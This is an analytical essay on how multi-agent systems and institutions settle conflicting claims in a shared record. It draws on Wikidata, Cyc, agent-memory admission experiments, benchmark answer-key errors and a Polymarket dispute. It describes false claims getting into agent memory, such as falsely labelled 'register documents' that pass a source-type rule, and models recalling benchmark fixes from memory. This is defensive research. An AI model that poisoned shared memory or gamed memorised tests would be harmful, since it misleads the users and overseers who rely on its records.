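Wikidata keeps conflicting statements side by side. Vrandečić and Krötzsch think it would be naive to expect everyone to agree on the true data, so Wikidata records the population of Rome that a particular source published for a particular year, rather than a single "true population". A similar record could state that the sensor agent reported 52 and the contractor reported 48. Both statements would be true even if one measurement was wrong.

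The drafting agent would still need a figure for its letter. Wikidata's editors can mark the most relevant, current statements as preferred, and irrelevant or unverified ones as deprecated. If the agent uses only preferred statements, whoever marks them as preferred is the arbiter. On Wikidata, the community does this through public editing. Someone would need to do the same for the plant's record.

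Some evidence suggests that keeping both claims makes readers more careful. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the answering model repeated a false entry much less often when a true one stood beside it. It gave only the false value in 15% of cases with one false entry beside the true one, and in 42% with three or more, though the 42% rests on only 24 cases. In all the scenarios compared, an official document later confirmed the true claim. Readers might do worse with 52 and 48, where nothing comparable supports either figure.

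### Separate contexts in Cyc

Cyc, a long-running project to give computers common sense, keeps conflicting claims apart by recording the assumptions behind them. Lenat (1998) recounts in *The Dimensions of Context-Space* that Cyc's builders at first put every fact and rule into one flat "world". This became increasingly difficult, and in 1989, when Cyc passed 100,000 rules, they divided it into hundreds of contexts. Each context, also called a microtheory (Cycorp, *Microtheory*), groups claims that share a set of assumptions. R. V. Guha, who did most of the programming, described the method in his 1991 doctoral thesis.

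McCarthy and Buvac (1997), in *Formalizing Context (Expanded Notes)*, write *ist*(*c*, *p*) for "*p* is true in context *c*". The two reports become:

- *ist*(sensor log, the March mean was 52)
- *ist*(contractor's report, the March mean was 48)

These don't contradict each other, so a solver can't use them to prove that the inspector took a bribe. They also preserve more information than the statement "the mean was 52 or it wasn't", which is true whatever happened. *Microtheories*, a paper on using Cyc's contexts in the humanities, points out that a bare "or" statement like this leads to no useful conclusions and loses track of where each claim came from.

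A system can reason within each context. From the contractor's report and the monthly reading of the permit, it can derive that the plant complied, and from the sensor log it can derive a breach. To use either result elsewhere, it needs a "lifting" rule that carries claims from one context to another, such as "If the sensor was accurate throughout March, whatever holds in the sensor log holds in the regulator's file". Someone still has to judge whether the sensor was accurate, though the inspector's information is directly relevant.

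According to Lenat, Cyc's first version of this system was inadequate. Lifting took so much computation that the builders allowed only trivial cases of it. People therefore gained little from stating a context's assumptions and rarely did so. It was also hard to decide which context a claim belonged to, and claims in different contexts sometimes couldn't be combined. For example, if the permit's rule is in one context and the figure of 52 is in another, a query from a third context may return no breach because it can't import both.

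In the plant case, "the sensor was accurate before 20 March" is the kind of assumption nobody would write down until someone questioned it. Lenat proposed locating each claim along twelve dimensions, such as time, place and topic, instead of writing out every context's assumptions separately. The time dimension could separate the sensor's readings before the recalibration from those after it.

### Eight policies for admitting claims

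Li and colleagues tested how well different policies keep false claims out of a shared record. Each policy has access to every proposed claim, the text and type of its cited sources, and the current record. Each team had six agents running Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B or Claude Opus 5, with 100 configurations for each model family. In one scenario, two agents receive web texts that name different people as the new head of an invented county board. Two rounds later, another agent receives a register document that confirms one of the names. After six rounds, another instance of the team's model answers a question from the record alone.

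The table gives the lowest and highest results among the four families. It gives false answers as a share of all configurations, and correct answers as a share of those that had a true value to report.

| Policy | What the system admits | False answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private only | Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Share all | Everything | 0.32–0.47 | 0.65–0.77 |
| Majority vote | Claims with a supporting source and no visible contradiction | 0.34–0.45 | 0.62–0.77 |
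| Model as judge | Claims that a language model approves | 0.19–0.45 | 0.40–0.78 |
| Source-type rule | Recent, uncontradicted claims from an authoritative type of source | 0.06–0.09 | 0.58–0.65 |
| Independence vote | Claims with two supporting sources after merging near-duplicates | 0.11–0.18 | 0.17 |
| DEPEN | As above, but also discounts suspected copiers | 0.11–0.18 | 0.15–0.17 |
| Review all correlated | Claims whose supporting sources don't appear to be related | 0.11–0.18 | 0.13–0.17 |

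The source-type rule did best, lowering the share of false answers to 0.06–0.09, compared with 0.22–0.47 for most other policies that still answered regularly. Claude Opus 5, judging claims from its own team, lowered it to 0.19, but the share of correct answers also fell, to 0.40. The policies that looked for independent support also reduced false answers, but mainly because they admitted few claims at all. The independence vote admitted 12 to 31% of the false claims it received and only 5 to 13% of the true ones.

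Checking claims against their cited sources hardly helped. Li and colleagues tested such a check from A-MemGuard, a published system. It rejected 18% of false claims with Llama, and 1% or none with the other model families, because the false claims came with source text that supported them. A check like this would pass the figure of 48, since that figure appears in the contractor's report.

The falsehoods also came mostly from the sources rather than from agents repeating one another. When the researchers stopped the agents from reading the shared record, Claude's teams proposed about a quarter as many claims, but the number of false entries fell only from 28 to 27. This test used the share-all policy, so it doesn't show whether repetition would cause a policy that counts supporters to accept false claims.

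### The right label on a false claim

The source-type rule relies on labels. Li and colleagues tested this by giving one agent a false claim and a reworded copy of it. When the copy was labelled "web text", the rule kept the claim out and none of the answers were false. When the copy was labelled "register document", 70% of the answers were false. The rule could not detect that the supposed register document only repeated the other source.

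The false register documents appeared in 10 of each family's 100 configurations, or 40 in all, and a 70% rate of false answers on those 40 gives 28. The rule's overall rates of 0.06 to 0.09 also add up to 28 false answers across the four families, so all of its false answers came from these configurations. The rule's main result, its low overall rate of false answers, therefore depends on how often the researchers labelled a falsehood as official. In an organisation whose official records are often wrong, the same rule would do much worse.

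The rule can also leave out truths that no official source has recorded. It led to correct answers in 90% of cases in two groups of scenarios, but in none in a third group, where it admitted nothing. For the plant, a rule that treated sensor logs as authoritative and contractors' reports as ordinary text would put 52 in the record. That figure would still be labeled authoritative if the sensor had been reading too high for months.

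### Independent sources that are both wrong

The independence vote rejected word-for-word copies, but reworded copies of a false claim passed its similarity check and led to false answers in about two thirds of cases. To test whether the vote failed only because it was bad at recognising copies, Li and colleagues gave it perfect information about which sources had copied which. No real system would have this information.

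The policy then rejected every copy, whether the claim was true or false. But when two sources supported a claim independently, it admitted true claims in 18 of 20 configurations and false ones in 19 of 20. Perfect knowledge of copying didn't help the policy separate true claims from false ones, because two sources can both be wrong without either copying the other. If the contractor made its own measurement, its instrument and the plant's sensor could both have been faulty in March for unrelated reasons.

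Independent support still has value. The researchers included false claims with independent support as often as true ones, so the test couldn't show how often false claims get such support in practice. If two sources are each wrong 10% of the time and err independently, both will be wrong only 1% of the time. As with correlated votes, the value of a second source depends on how reliable it is and whether its errors are related to the first source's errors.

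Because all the scenarios are fictional, Li and colleagues could know which claims were true and who had copied whom, but the results don't show how often these failures occur in real systems. Many of the comparisons rest on ten configurations per family, and the researchers report them without statistical tests. A language model decided whether each proposed claim was false, and a human who labelled 120 of the claims without seeing the model's verdicts agreed with it on 87%.

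None of the policies withdrew entries either, so all 1,695 false entries admitted across the runs stayed in the record. The software had options to contest or replace an entry, and a system that let the inspector use them might do better.

### Tracing a claim to its source

Good provenance could at least help someone check where an official-looking claim came from. Margalit and colleagues tested whether MemClaw preserves provenance. They created 50 chains of four entries, in which each entry after the first named the one it came from. Software traced every chain back to its start and identified the right writer at each step.

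The test software supplied those links itself, but working agents may not. Li and colleagues told their agents to declare any shared entry that a claim relied on, but in the 60 basic configurations, the Qwen agents proposed 78 claims under the share-all policy and declared no entries. Without those declarations, even a perfectly reliable store would have nothing to trace. If the two agents that repeat the contractor's figure don't mention the contractor, each chain ends with the agent that entered the copy.

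MemClaw also restricts which agents can read an entry, so the inspector can't dispute a figure that she isn't allowed to read. But in the tests, an agent with the lowest relevant level of trust could fetch another group's entry if it knew the entry's identifier. After the developers fixed this, the service refused all 36 such requests in a new test. Of 164 searches, 72 had also returned an entry from outside the permitted scope, though a separate test of 80 searches between groups found no leaks.

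Margalit and colleagues evaluated their own service with their own test software and had no other service to compare it with. They acknowledge that this isn't an independent audit. The favourable results are somewhat easier to believe because they also published the access failure and the problem with the near-duplicate filter.

Even a complete, tamper-proof history wouldn't determine which of two conflicting claims to accept. In *Trust graphs don't scale themselves*, nakadai describes one agent publishing a legal interpretation and another publishing an engineering interpretation that contradicts it. Both claims have valid signatures and dates, and the store keeps both. The proposed solution is a hierarchy that specifies whose claims are binding in which domain, with agreements for conflicts between domains. nakadai accepts that someone has to set it up.

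For the plant, the regulator could have the final say on the permit and the technician on the sensor. But whether the plant broke its emission limit depends on both, so the system would also need a rule for combining their answers. Cuadros and colleagues require a named person to ratify shared entries. That person could combine the answers, but might not understand both subjects.

### Wikipedia, Grokipedia and their sources

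People also disagree about which sources belong on the list. Wikipedia's volunteer editors classify some sources as generally unreliable or deprecated. Larry Sanger, a Wikipedia co-founder and now one of its main critics, wants it to abolish what he calls source blacklists. According to DiResta's *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, Sanger argues that Wikipedia has adopted a globalist, academic, secular and progressive worldview. He thinks its editors accept CNN and *The Washington Post* but avoid *The Federalist* and *The Epoch Times* because of partisan bias. Elon Musk makes a similar complaint and launched Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia, to "purge out the propaganda".

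DiResta defends Wikipedia, noting that its rules are public, anyone can join the arguments about them, and someone who objects to an article can present evidence to human editors and appeal. Grokipedia launched with no human editors or discussion pages, only a form for sending suggestions to the chatbot. DiResta also argues that many of Wikipedia's critics want to restore discredited claims, such as that vaccines cause autism, by getting the outlets that publish them accepted as sources.

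She is a party to the dispute because Grokipedia's article about her said that her team at Stanford had censored 22 million tweets. She says this claim was false and took about two weeks to correct.

The critics' motives don't settle whether Wikipedia's list is fair. Its editors could be right to exclude an outlet that often publishes falsehoods and still be more lenient towards equally careless outlets whose politics they share. To test Sanger's charge, someone would have to compare the error rates of accepted and rejected outlets, using a standard both sides agree on. Wikipedia's public rules make such a comparison easier to demand, which is an advantage, but they don't guarantee that the list is fair.

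Hal Triedman and Alexios Mantzarlis of Cornell Tech compared the citations in Grokipedia and Wikipedia. According to DiResta, they found that 85.3% of Grokipedia's articles on controversial subjects cited sources that Wikipedia's editors consider generally unreliable, compared with 53% of Wikipedia's. For blacklisted sources, the figures were nearly 22% and 2.0%. Because the comparison uses Wikipedia's classification, it shows mainly that the two encyclopedias have different standards for sources, which Musk would probably not dispute. Grokipedia also cited the white nationalist forum Stormfront 42 times. This is a stronger point against it, although the count alone doesn't show whether the articles relied on the forum or only described it.

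Sanger also proposes that Wikipedia publish parallel articles with declared viewpoints. These would resemble Cyc's contexts, since each article could be consistent with its own assumptions. Readers could see what each side believes and which sources it uses, but they would have to choose for themselves between the articles.

Agreement between the two encyclopedias is also weak evidence. Mantzarlis reports that Grokipedia copied or lightly paraphrased most of its content from Wikipedia, so an agent that finds the same statement in both may have found only one source. Where they differ, a rule that admits any claim from an "encyclopedia" would give both versions the same standing, so the record's designer would have to specify which encyclopedia counts.

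## The objection that an anchor only moves the disagreement

If the designer picks Wikipedia, someone who thinks Wikipedia is biased will reject what the record takes from it and argue about the designer's choice instead. The same could happen with any anchor, which suggests a general objection:

1. To settle a claim, an anchor needs a vocabulary, premises, rules, a translation from ordinary language and a ranking of sources.
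2. The anchor can't itself justify these choices.
3. People who dispute the claim can dispute the choices instead.
4. So an anchor moves disagreement without ending it.

In the plant case, a solver might derive a breach from the sensor's mean of 52. The contractor could object that the sensor was faulty, that the mean should include the hours when the plant was idle, or that the system shouldn't rank a sensor above the contractor's own report. The solver can't resolve any of these objections.

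Some anchors don't have every part on the list. A Lean proof needs no ranking of sources, and looking up a date in a register takes hardly any inference. But the objection requires only one open choice per anchor, and every anchor discussed so far has at least one.

### The problem of the criterion

The claim that an anchor can't justify itself is much older than computers. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm (1982), in *The Problem of the Criterion*, takes his version from Montaigne. We need a procedure that separates true appearances from false ones to know whether things are as they seem, but we can't know whether the procedure works unless we already know which appearances are true. Engineers who need correctly labelled examples to build a misinformation detector face the same circularity.

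If we use a method to choose between methods, we then have to ask how to choose that method. Reasons for a particular claim can also keep requiring further reasons. The orchestrator might trust the technician's test because of the label on the gas cylinder, trust the label because the supplier compared the gas with a reference sample, and trust the sample because a national laboratory certified it. People eventually stop asking, and the reason they stop at has no further support.

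Chisholm describes three responses. Sceptics conclude that we can't know anything. "Methodists" start with a criterion and use it to sort beliefs, as John Locke did when he required beliefs to come from sense experience. "Particularists" start with clear cases of knowledge, such as "this is a hand", and work out criteria that fit them. Chisholm, a particularist, objects that methodists choose a sweeping criterion arbitrarily, and that Hume's strict version of Locke's would rule out knowledge of trees and houses.

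Chisholm derives a criterion from clear cases, which is to trust the senses unless the occasion gives a reason for doubt. An orchestrator that treated instruments this way would accept 52 until it learned of the recalibration, and then look more closely. By contrast, a rule that trusts every "register document" is methodist, and in Li and colleagues' experiment it admitted false claims with that label.

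Chisholm admits that his solution begs the question, since a sceptic or a methodist would reject his starting point, but he thinks every solution begs the question. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion* likewise finds that each response seems to have a drawback. One drawback of trusting a source before checking it is that its own reports could then seem to confirm that it is reliable. The sensor reads 52 on Monday, so the orchestrator accepts that emissions were 52 and notes that the sensor was right. After a month of this, the sensor has a perfect record. But if we must know that a source is reliable before we trust it, the original problem returns, as the encyclopedia's *Epistemic Circularity* explains.

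An anchor seems unable to justify itself from nothing, but the parties to a dispute rarely need it to. If the sensor agent and the contractor both accept a laboratory's measurements from ten days in February, they can compare each instrument with those measurements, even if a sceptic outside the dispute doubts the laboratory.

### Rules that nobody can be forced to follow

One might expect disputes to stop at the rules of inference. Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, published in 1895, is a short dialogue about why they might not. The Tortoise accepts two statements:

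- (A) If two things are each equal to a third, they are equal to each other.
- (B) Two sides of a certain triangle are each equal to a third length.

The Tortoise doesn't yet accept the conclusion (Z), that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks him to accept (C), that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise agrees and has Achilles write it down, but still doesn't accept Z. He says he would also need (D), that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Months later they have reached 1,001 steps.

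A contractor could likewise accept that the mean was 52 and that a mean above 50 is a breach, but refuse to conclude that there was a breach until someone added a premise linking the two, and then demand another premise.

The usual lesson is that a rule of inference isn't another premise. A solver avoids the regress because it carries out its rules as instructions, so it derives the breach in a few steps and stops. It can't make the contractor accept the result, but a contractor who argued like this would probably persuade nobody, and the record would still show the breach.

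More practically, a language model that fills in missing premises while translating an argument could make almost any argument pass a solver's check. In *The Logic of Deep Disagreements*, the philosopher Robert Fogelin (1985) points out that anyone can make an argument valid by adding the premise "if these premises are true, so is the conclusion". For example, "The inspector looked worried, so the plant broke its limit" becomes valid if we add "If the inspector looked worried, the plant broke its limit". The added premise would at least be on record, so the contractor could challenge it.

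### Disagreement about logic itself

Unlike the Tortoise, some logicians have reasons for rejecting particular rules. In *Logical Disagreement*, Andersen (2023) distinguishes three meanings of "logical disagreement". Two people may disagree about a single claim, such as whether it is valid to infer B from A and "if A, then B". They may favour different theories of logic as a whole, such as classical or paraconsistent logic. Or one person may officially prefer one logic while using a logic of different strength to prove results about it. For example, an engineer might choose Belnap's logic for the record but prove its properties with classical logic.

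A disagreement between theories could affect the plant. If a log records that either the sensor or the contractor's instrument was faulty, and a test finds no fault in the contractor's instrument, a classical solver infers that the sensor was faulty. Belnap's logic does not allow that inference. Both systems have the same entries, and those entries don't determine which logic to use.

Philosophers have proposed general rules for how to respond when someone equally competent disagrees with you. Andersen argues that no such rule can be completely general, partly because none works satisfactorily when the disagreement is about logic. He also considers whether agreement between different logics is a reason to trust a logical rule they share. Agreement might be a reason if the logics were independent methods, but he finds it hard to say what would make them independent. A similar difficulty arose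 with Kohli's nine judges, although the overlap between their errors could at least be measured.

For the plant, this is possible but remote. The derivation of a breach from a mean of 52 is valid in both classical logic and intuitionistic logic, a stricter system that rejects some classical proofs. Few contractors would contest it by arguing for a different logic.

### Tarski's theorem

The logician Alfred Tarski proved in 1933 that a sufficiently rich formal language can't define truth for its own sentences. Unlike Liu's argument about grounding, Tarski's proof works, but it supports the objection less than it might seem to.

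Take a formal language that can express the arithmetic of whole numbers. If logicians give each sentence a number, the language can describe its own sentences indirectly. Now suppose it had a formula *True* that applied to exactly the numbers of its true sentences. A contradiction follows in three steps:

1. For every sentence *p*, *True*("*p*") would hold if and only if *p* does.
2. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence *L* that holds if and only if *True*("*L*") does not.
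3. By the first step, *True*("*L*") holds if and only if *L* does. So *L* holds if and only if it doesn't.

The language therefore has no such formula. Logicians can define truth for it in a richer language, but they need a still richer language to define truth for the richer one. This series of languages has no end, much like Chisholm's series of methods.

But the theorem concerns a definition that covers every sentence at once, and nobody needs one to settle the March mean. Having one wouldn't help much either. It would imply that "The March mean was 52" is true if and only if the March mean was 52, which the sensor agent and the contractor already accept.

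The theorem also allows programs to decide the truth of many mathematical sentences. Tarski found a procedure that does this for any first-order sentence about the addition, multiplication and order of real numbers. His theorem doesn't rule this out because that language can't define the set of whole numbers. The plant's formulas add 31 daily values, divide by 31 and compare the result with 50, so the procedure covers them. Whether the parties accept a richer language for defining truth doesn't determine whether they agree about the sensor.

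### Which premise to give up

The philosopher W. V. Quine gave the objection stronger support in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951). He argued that we test our statements against experience together, not one at a time, so anyone can keep a favourite statement, whatever happens, by changing enough of the others. The physicist Pierre Duhem had made a similar point about experiments in physics, which always rely on assumptions about the instruments.

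Suppose the technician's test on 20 March found the sensor reading 4 units too high. If the same error affected all nineteen earlier days, the true mean was about 49.5, just under the limit. The sensor agent could still defend 52 by claiming that the supplier mislabelled the gas, that the technician wrote down the wrong number, or that the error began that morning. The test record doesn't rule out any of these.

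But each defence has consequences that someone can check. A mislabelled cylinder would have given odd results for every other sensor the technician tested with it. An error that began on 20 March should appear as a jump in that morning's readings. If there is no jump, the agent needs another excuse, and its position gets steadily less plausible. Quine thought that we prefer to revise our beliefs in the way that disturbs the rest of them least, and that this is reasonable. But two people can measure the disturbance differently, so they may not always agree.

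### Deep disagreements

Fogelin argues that reasons can't settle some disagreements. In what he calls a normal argument, people share many beliefs, as well as procedures for resolving disagreements. If two baseball fans disagree about how many triples a player hit last year, they look it up. People can show that a record book contains a mistake, but someone who objected to relying on official record books in general would probably be ignored, because the others take the books' reliability for granted.

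This is an anchor that really does end disputes. It works because the fans accepted the book before they disagreed.

A deep disagreement arises when the parties' underlying principles conflict. Fogelin's example is the dispute over affirmative action quotas. One side assumes that only individuals have moral claims, and the other assumes that social groups can have them too. Both sides might agree on all the history and statistics, argue carefully and without bias, and still disagree about quotas. Stating the assumptions openly wouldn't necessarily help, because each belongs to a system of beliefs that support one another. Fogelin concludes that no rational procedure can settle such disputes.

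Philosophers have disputed this conclusion. Lugg's reply, *Deep Disagreement and Informal logic* (1986), is subtitled "No Cause for Alarm". Larry Wright separates Fogelin's modest claim that argument can't resolve some disputes from his more radical claim that they can't be resolved rationally at all. The distinction seems right, since people can also change their minds rationally through new experience. Godden, in *Wittgenstein and the logic of deep disagreement*, discusses cases in which reason helps to resolve deep disagreements.

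Fogelin also says that deep disagreements need not be common, and that heated ones often aren't deep. The plant dispute isn't deep, because both sides accept that instruments can measure emissions and that the permit sets a limit. The dispute over Wikipedia's sources comes closer to being deep, because each side could defend its list by citing outlets on that list. But both sides still accept many facts, such as election results and court rulings, that they could use to test an outlet's reporting.

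### When the answer key is wrong

Two recent corrections involving benchmarks illustrate the objection. Developers use benchmarks, which are sets of problems with an answer key, to compare AI models. The key is supposed to settle whether a model's answer is right.

SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix real bugs in software. A model gets a description of the bug and the code from before the fix, then writes a change that must pass hidden tests. OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems from an earlier version and keeping 500.

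In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 of these problems, which its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests required details of one solution. For example, one test looked for a function called "get_annotation", a name that the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description hadn't asked for. The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

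The Decoder reported the 59.4% as a share of the whole benchmark, but OpenAI had audited only problems that a model often failed, where flawed tests are more likely. It found flaws in about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%. The Decoder also suggested that OpenAI may have had a strategic motive, since a benchmark that models have seen during training can make OpenAI's rivals look better. OpenAI did find that its own GPT-5.2 and models from Anthropic and Google could reproduce some of the original fixes from memory. A model that remembers the name "get_annotation" can pass the flawed test, which rejects an equally good fix under another name.

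OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement and later audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as suspect. Software agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, classified 200 of the flagged tasks as broken, and human engineers reviewing the same tasks classified 249 as broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

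This case illustrates the objection well, because the dispute moved from the models' answers to the tests, then to a second benchmark, and then to a difference between two groups of auditors. But the last dispute was much smaller than the first. The auditors disagreed about whether 27.4% or 34.1% of the tasks were broken, and either figure was enough to justify withdrawing the recommendation.

The other correction concerned mathematics, where answers don't depend on a programmer's choice of names. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult problems that expert mathematicians wrote and reviewed. Epoch AI, which runs it, had second reviewers check a random sample, and they found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that a review using AI had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers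 1-3 (v2)* (2026), the version released in June addressed errors in 42%. Epoch corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12.

The difference between 5% and 42% is large, though the two reviews may have counted different things as errors. Either way, many wrong entries remained in the key after the first expert review and the later spot checks. Anyone who had used one of those entries to reject a model's correct answer would have been wrong, and most people would have believed the key.

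Mathematicians could at least demonstrate errors of this kind. In the discussion of *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a critic called one of the public sample problems nonsense as stated. The problem's author agreed that a formula in it was nonsense, and Epoch fixed it, but the author thought calling the whole problem nonsense was too strong. They agreed on the mathematics, and their only remaining disagreement was about how to describe the mistake.

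### Did Zelenskyy wear a suit?

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if some event happens, so someone has to rule on whether it did. Polymarket, one of the largest, relies on a system called UMA. Kota (2026) explains in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* that someone proposes an answer and puts down a deposit. The answer stands if nobody challenges it within a set period of between two hours and two days. Disputes can go to a vote among holders of UMA's digital tokens, and those who vote for the losing answer forfeit some of their tokens.

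In 2025, traders bet more than $200 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July. According to Protos' *Polymarket suitgate*, the answer would be "Yes" if he was "photographed or videotaped wearing a suit between May 22 and June 30, 2025". The Defiant's *Polymarket Caught in Crossfire Over Zelenskyy Suit Bet* reports that the rules also named an anchor, a "consensus of credible reporting".

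On 24 June, Zelenskyy attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. A BBC headline called it a black suit, and several other outlets described it as a suit. But on 1 July, Polymarket stated that a consensus of credible reporting had not confirmed that he wore one, according to Protos' *Polymarket’s $58M Zelenskyy suit bet will be decided today*. UMA's answer went from "Yes" to a final "No" after two disputes, according to The Defiant's *Zelenskyy's Fashion Tests Polymarket*.

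Everyone agreed on what Zelensky had worn because they could see the photographs, but they argued about whether it counted as a suit, and then about whether news headlines could settle that. Under the market's rules, the answer depended on credible reporting rather than tailoring or precedent, and by that standard "Yes" looks like the better answer. Defenders of "No" still had some support. CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces backlash over disputed $200M Zelensky ‘suit’ market* quotes a commentator who said that most people wouldn't recognise the outfit as a suit, and The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* reports that UMA had ruled in May that a similar outfit wasn't one.

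Some traders blamed the voters. Votes are proportional to tokens held, and *SoK* (2025), a survey of such markets published a few months later, found that the five largest accounts controlled 45.6% of the votes and the largest thirteen over 65%, enough to pass a ruling. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) notes that UMA's co-founder Hart Lambur rejected the claims of manipulation. Concentrated votes make manipulation easier but don't show that it happened here. *Accord* (2026), which proposes a competing system, reports a clearer case from March 2025, when one holder with about 25% of the votes changed the outcome of a $7 million market.

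The voting scheme has a weakness even without manipulation. Voters gain by matching the majority, so a rational voter tries to predict what the others will choose. According to *SoK*, this often works because everyone expects the others to choose the truth. But when the truth is unclear, voters can just as easily converge on an earlier ruling or the visible vote of a large holder. The May ruling may have influenced the suit vote in this way, regardless of what the newspapers wrote.

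Sometimes a market's format excludes the right answer. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) describes a market on the 2024 World Blitz Chess Championship that could have only one true outcome, although Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi both won.

### What the objection leaves out

People rarely dispute anchors on Polymarket, although the objection implies that they will because they can. Wen and colleagues found disputes in only 558 of 140,582 events, or about 0.4%. Many disputes also end without any argument about definitions. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that 53.93% of 3,323 UMA votes before June 2026 ended with the ruling "too early", which mostly meant that people had to wait.

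Disputes can often move to a new question and still end eventually. If half of the remaining disputes moved to a new question at each step and the other half ended, only about 1 in 1,000 would be left after ten steps.

An objector could reply that the remaining disputes may be the ones that matter most, as the money staked on the suit suggests. A lack of challenges also isn't proof of agreement, because a challenge requires a deposit, and some wrong answers aren't worth the trouble. Both points are fair. But a system that settles most claims cheaply leaves people more time for the difficult ones. Kota tested three language models on 1,189 questions from another market, Kalshi. When the models were unanimous and confident, which happened on 47% of the questions, their answer matched Kalshi's ruling 97.87% of the time. Kota suggests sending the rest to human arbiters. (Kalshi's rulings served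 as the answer key, so this measures agreement with an arbiter.)

The new dispute may also be easier to manage than the old one. If forty plants have the same permit and report monthly, one ruling on "exceed" covers 480 verdicts a year. The regulator can make that ruling before anyone knows which plants it will hurt. Critics can also attack the specific wording of a written definition, whereas they may never learn which meaning a panel of models applied.

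The objector replies that a mistake in the definition will also affect 480 verdicts. Each flawed test in SWE-bench Verified could reject correct fixes from every model that took it. Whoever writes the definition also gains a lot of power, so the companies that own the plants will spend more on influencing it. Designers also can't count on removing the ambiguity in advance. Wen and colleagues asked language models to predict from a market's rules whether a dispute would follow, and the best was right 57% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They conclude that disputes come mainly from later events and conflicting reports. The models may just have been bad at spotting ambiguity, but the people who wrote the suit rule also missed the ambiguity in it.

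Another reply is that checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Factoring 8,051 by trying each prime in turn takes 23 divisions, the last by 83. Once someone tells you that the factors are 83 and 97, you can confirm it with one multiplication. You don't have to trust that person, so people who distrust each other can still agree on the result. Lean proofs have the same advantage on a larger scale.

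This helps only when the question has a form that people can check easily. Checking whether a formal statement matches the original question can take an expert, as Aristotle's proof of the easier version of Erdős problem 124 showed. OpenAI needed at least six engineers per problem to find out whether some short tests were fair. Nobody can go back to March to check the plant's emissions.

People can agree on a procedure for correcting mistakes without agreeing on what ultimately justifies it. Mathematicians who disagree about what numbers are can still accept that a problem in FrontierMath contains an error. Epoch corrected 135 flawed problems there without first solving the problem of the criterion.

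The objection is that the procedure is just another anchor, and that whoever loses can dispute it, as the traders did when they attacked UMA's voting. This is true, but the market still closed. Keren distinguishes reasons to act from reasons to believe, and an accepted procedure can give everyone a reason to treat a question as closed, even those who think the ruling was wrong. The objection is therefore much stronger against someone who claims that an anchor guarantees truth than against a designer who wants an orderly way to decide what goes into the record and to correct it later.

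### The plant's four disputes again

The plant case included disputes over the measurement, whether the sources were independent, what "exceed" meant and who may decide. Anchors affect these disputes quite differently.

| Dispute | What could end it | Where it could move |
|---|---|---|
| Was the mean 52 or 48? | The technician's test and the readings around 20 March | Whether the gas label was right, and whether the error was constant |
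| Are the three reports of 48 independent? | A log or text comparison that shows copying | Whether the contractor used the sensor's own log |
| What does "exceed" mean? | A ruling by the regulator or a court | Whether the ruling fits the permit |
| Who may rule? | An appointment that the parties accept in advance | Whether the appointment was fair |

The dispute over the copied reports will probably end once a log shows that two agents took their figure from the contractor. The remaining question, about the contractor's method, has a factual answer.

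The measurement dispute could end too, but only if the technician kept a record. If the test found an error of 4 units and the readings suggest that it was constant, the contractor and the sensor agent have good reason to accept a mean of about 49.5. Without a record, they still disagree about 52 and 48, and the best entry may be "undecided". The objection doesn't cover this case, in which the anchor neither ends the dispute nor moves it, because nobody collected the evidence and no choice of vocabulary or rules can replace it.

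The dispute over "exceed" does move from the agents to the regulator. This is an improvement because the regulator, unlike the agents, has the authority to settle it. The dispute would become more urgent if the mean turned out to be 49.5, because the two readings could then give different verdicts.

Who has the authority to decide is the hardest question to settle with evidence. Neither the technician's notes nor a proof can establish that the regulator has the final say on the permit. If the contractor rejects the regulator's reading, it can go to court. The court's ruling will bind the contractor even if the contractor still thinks the court misread the permit.
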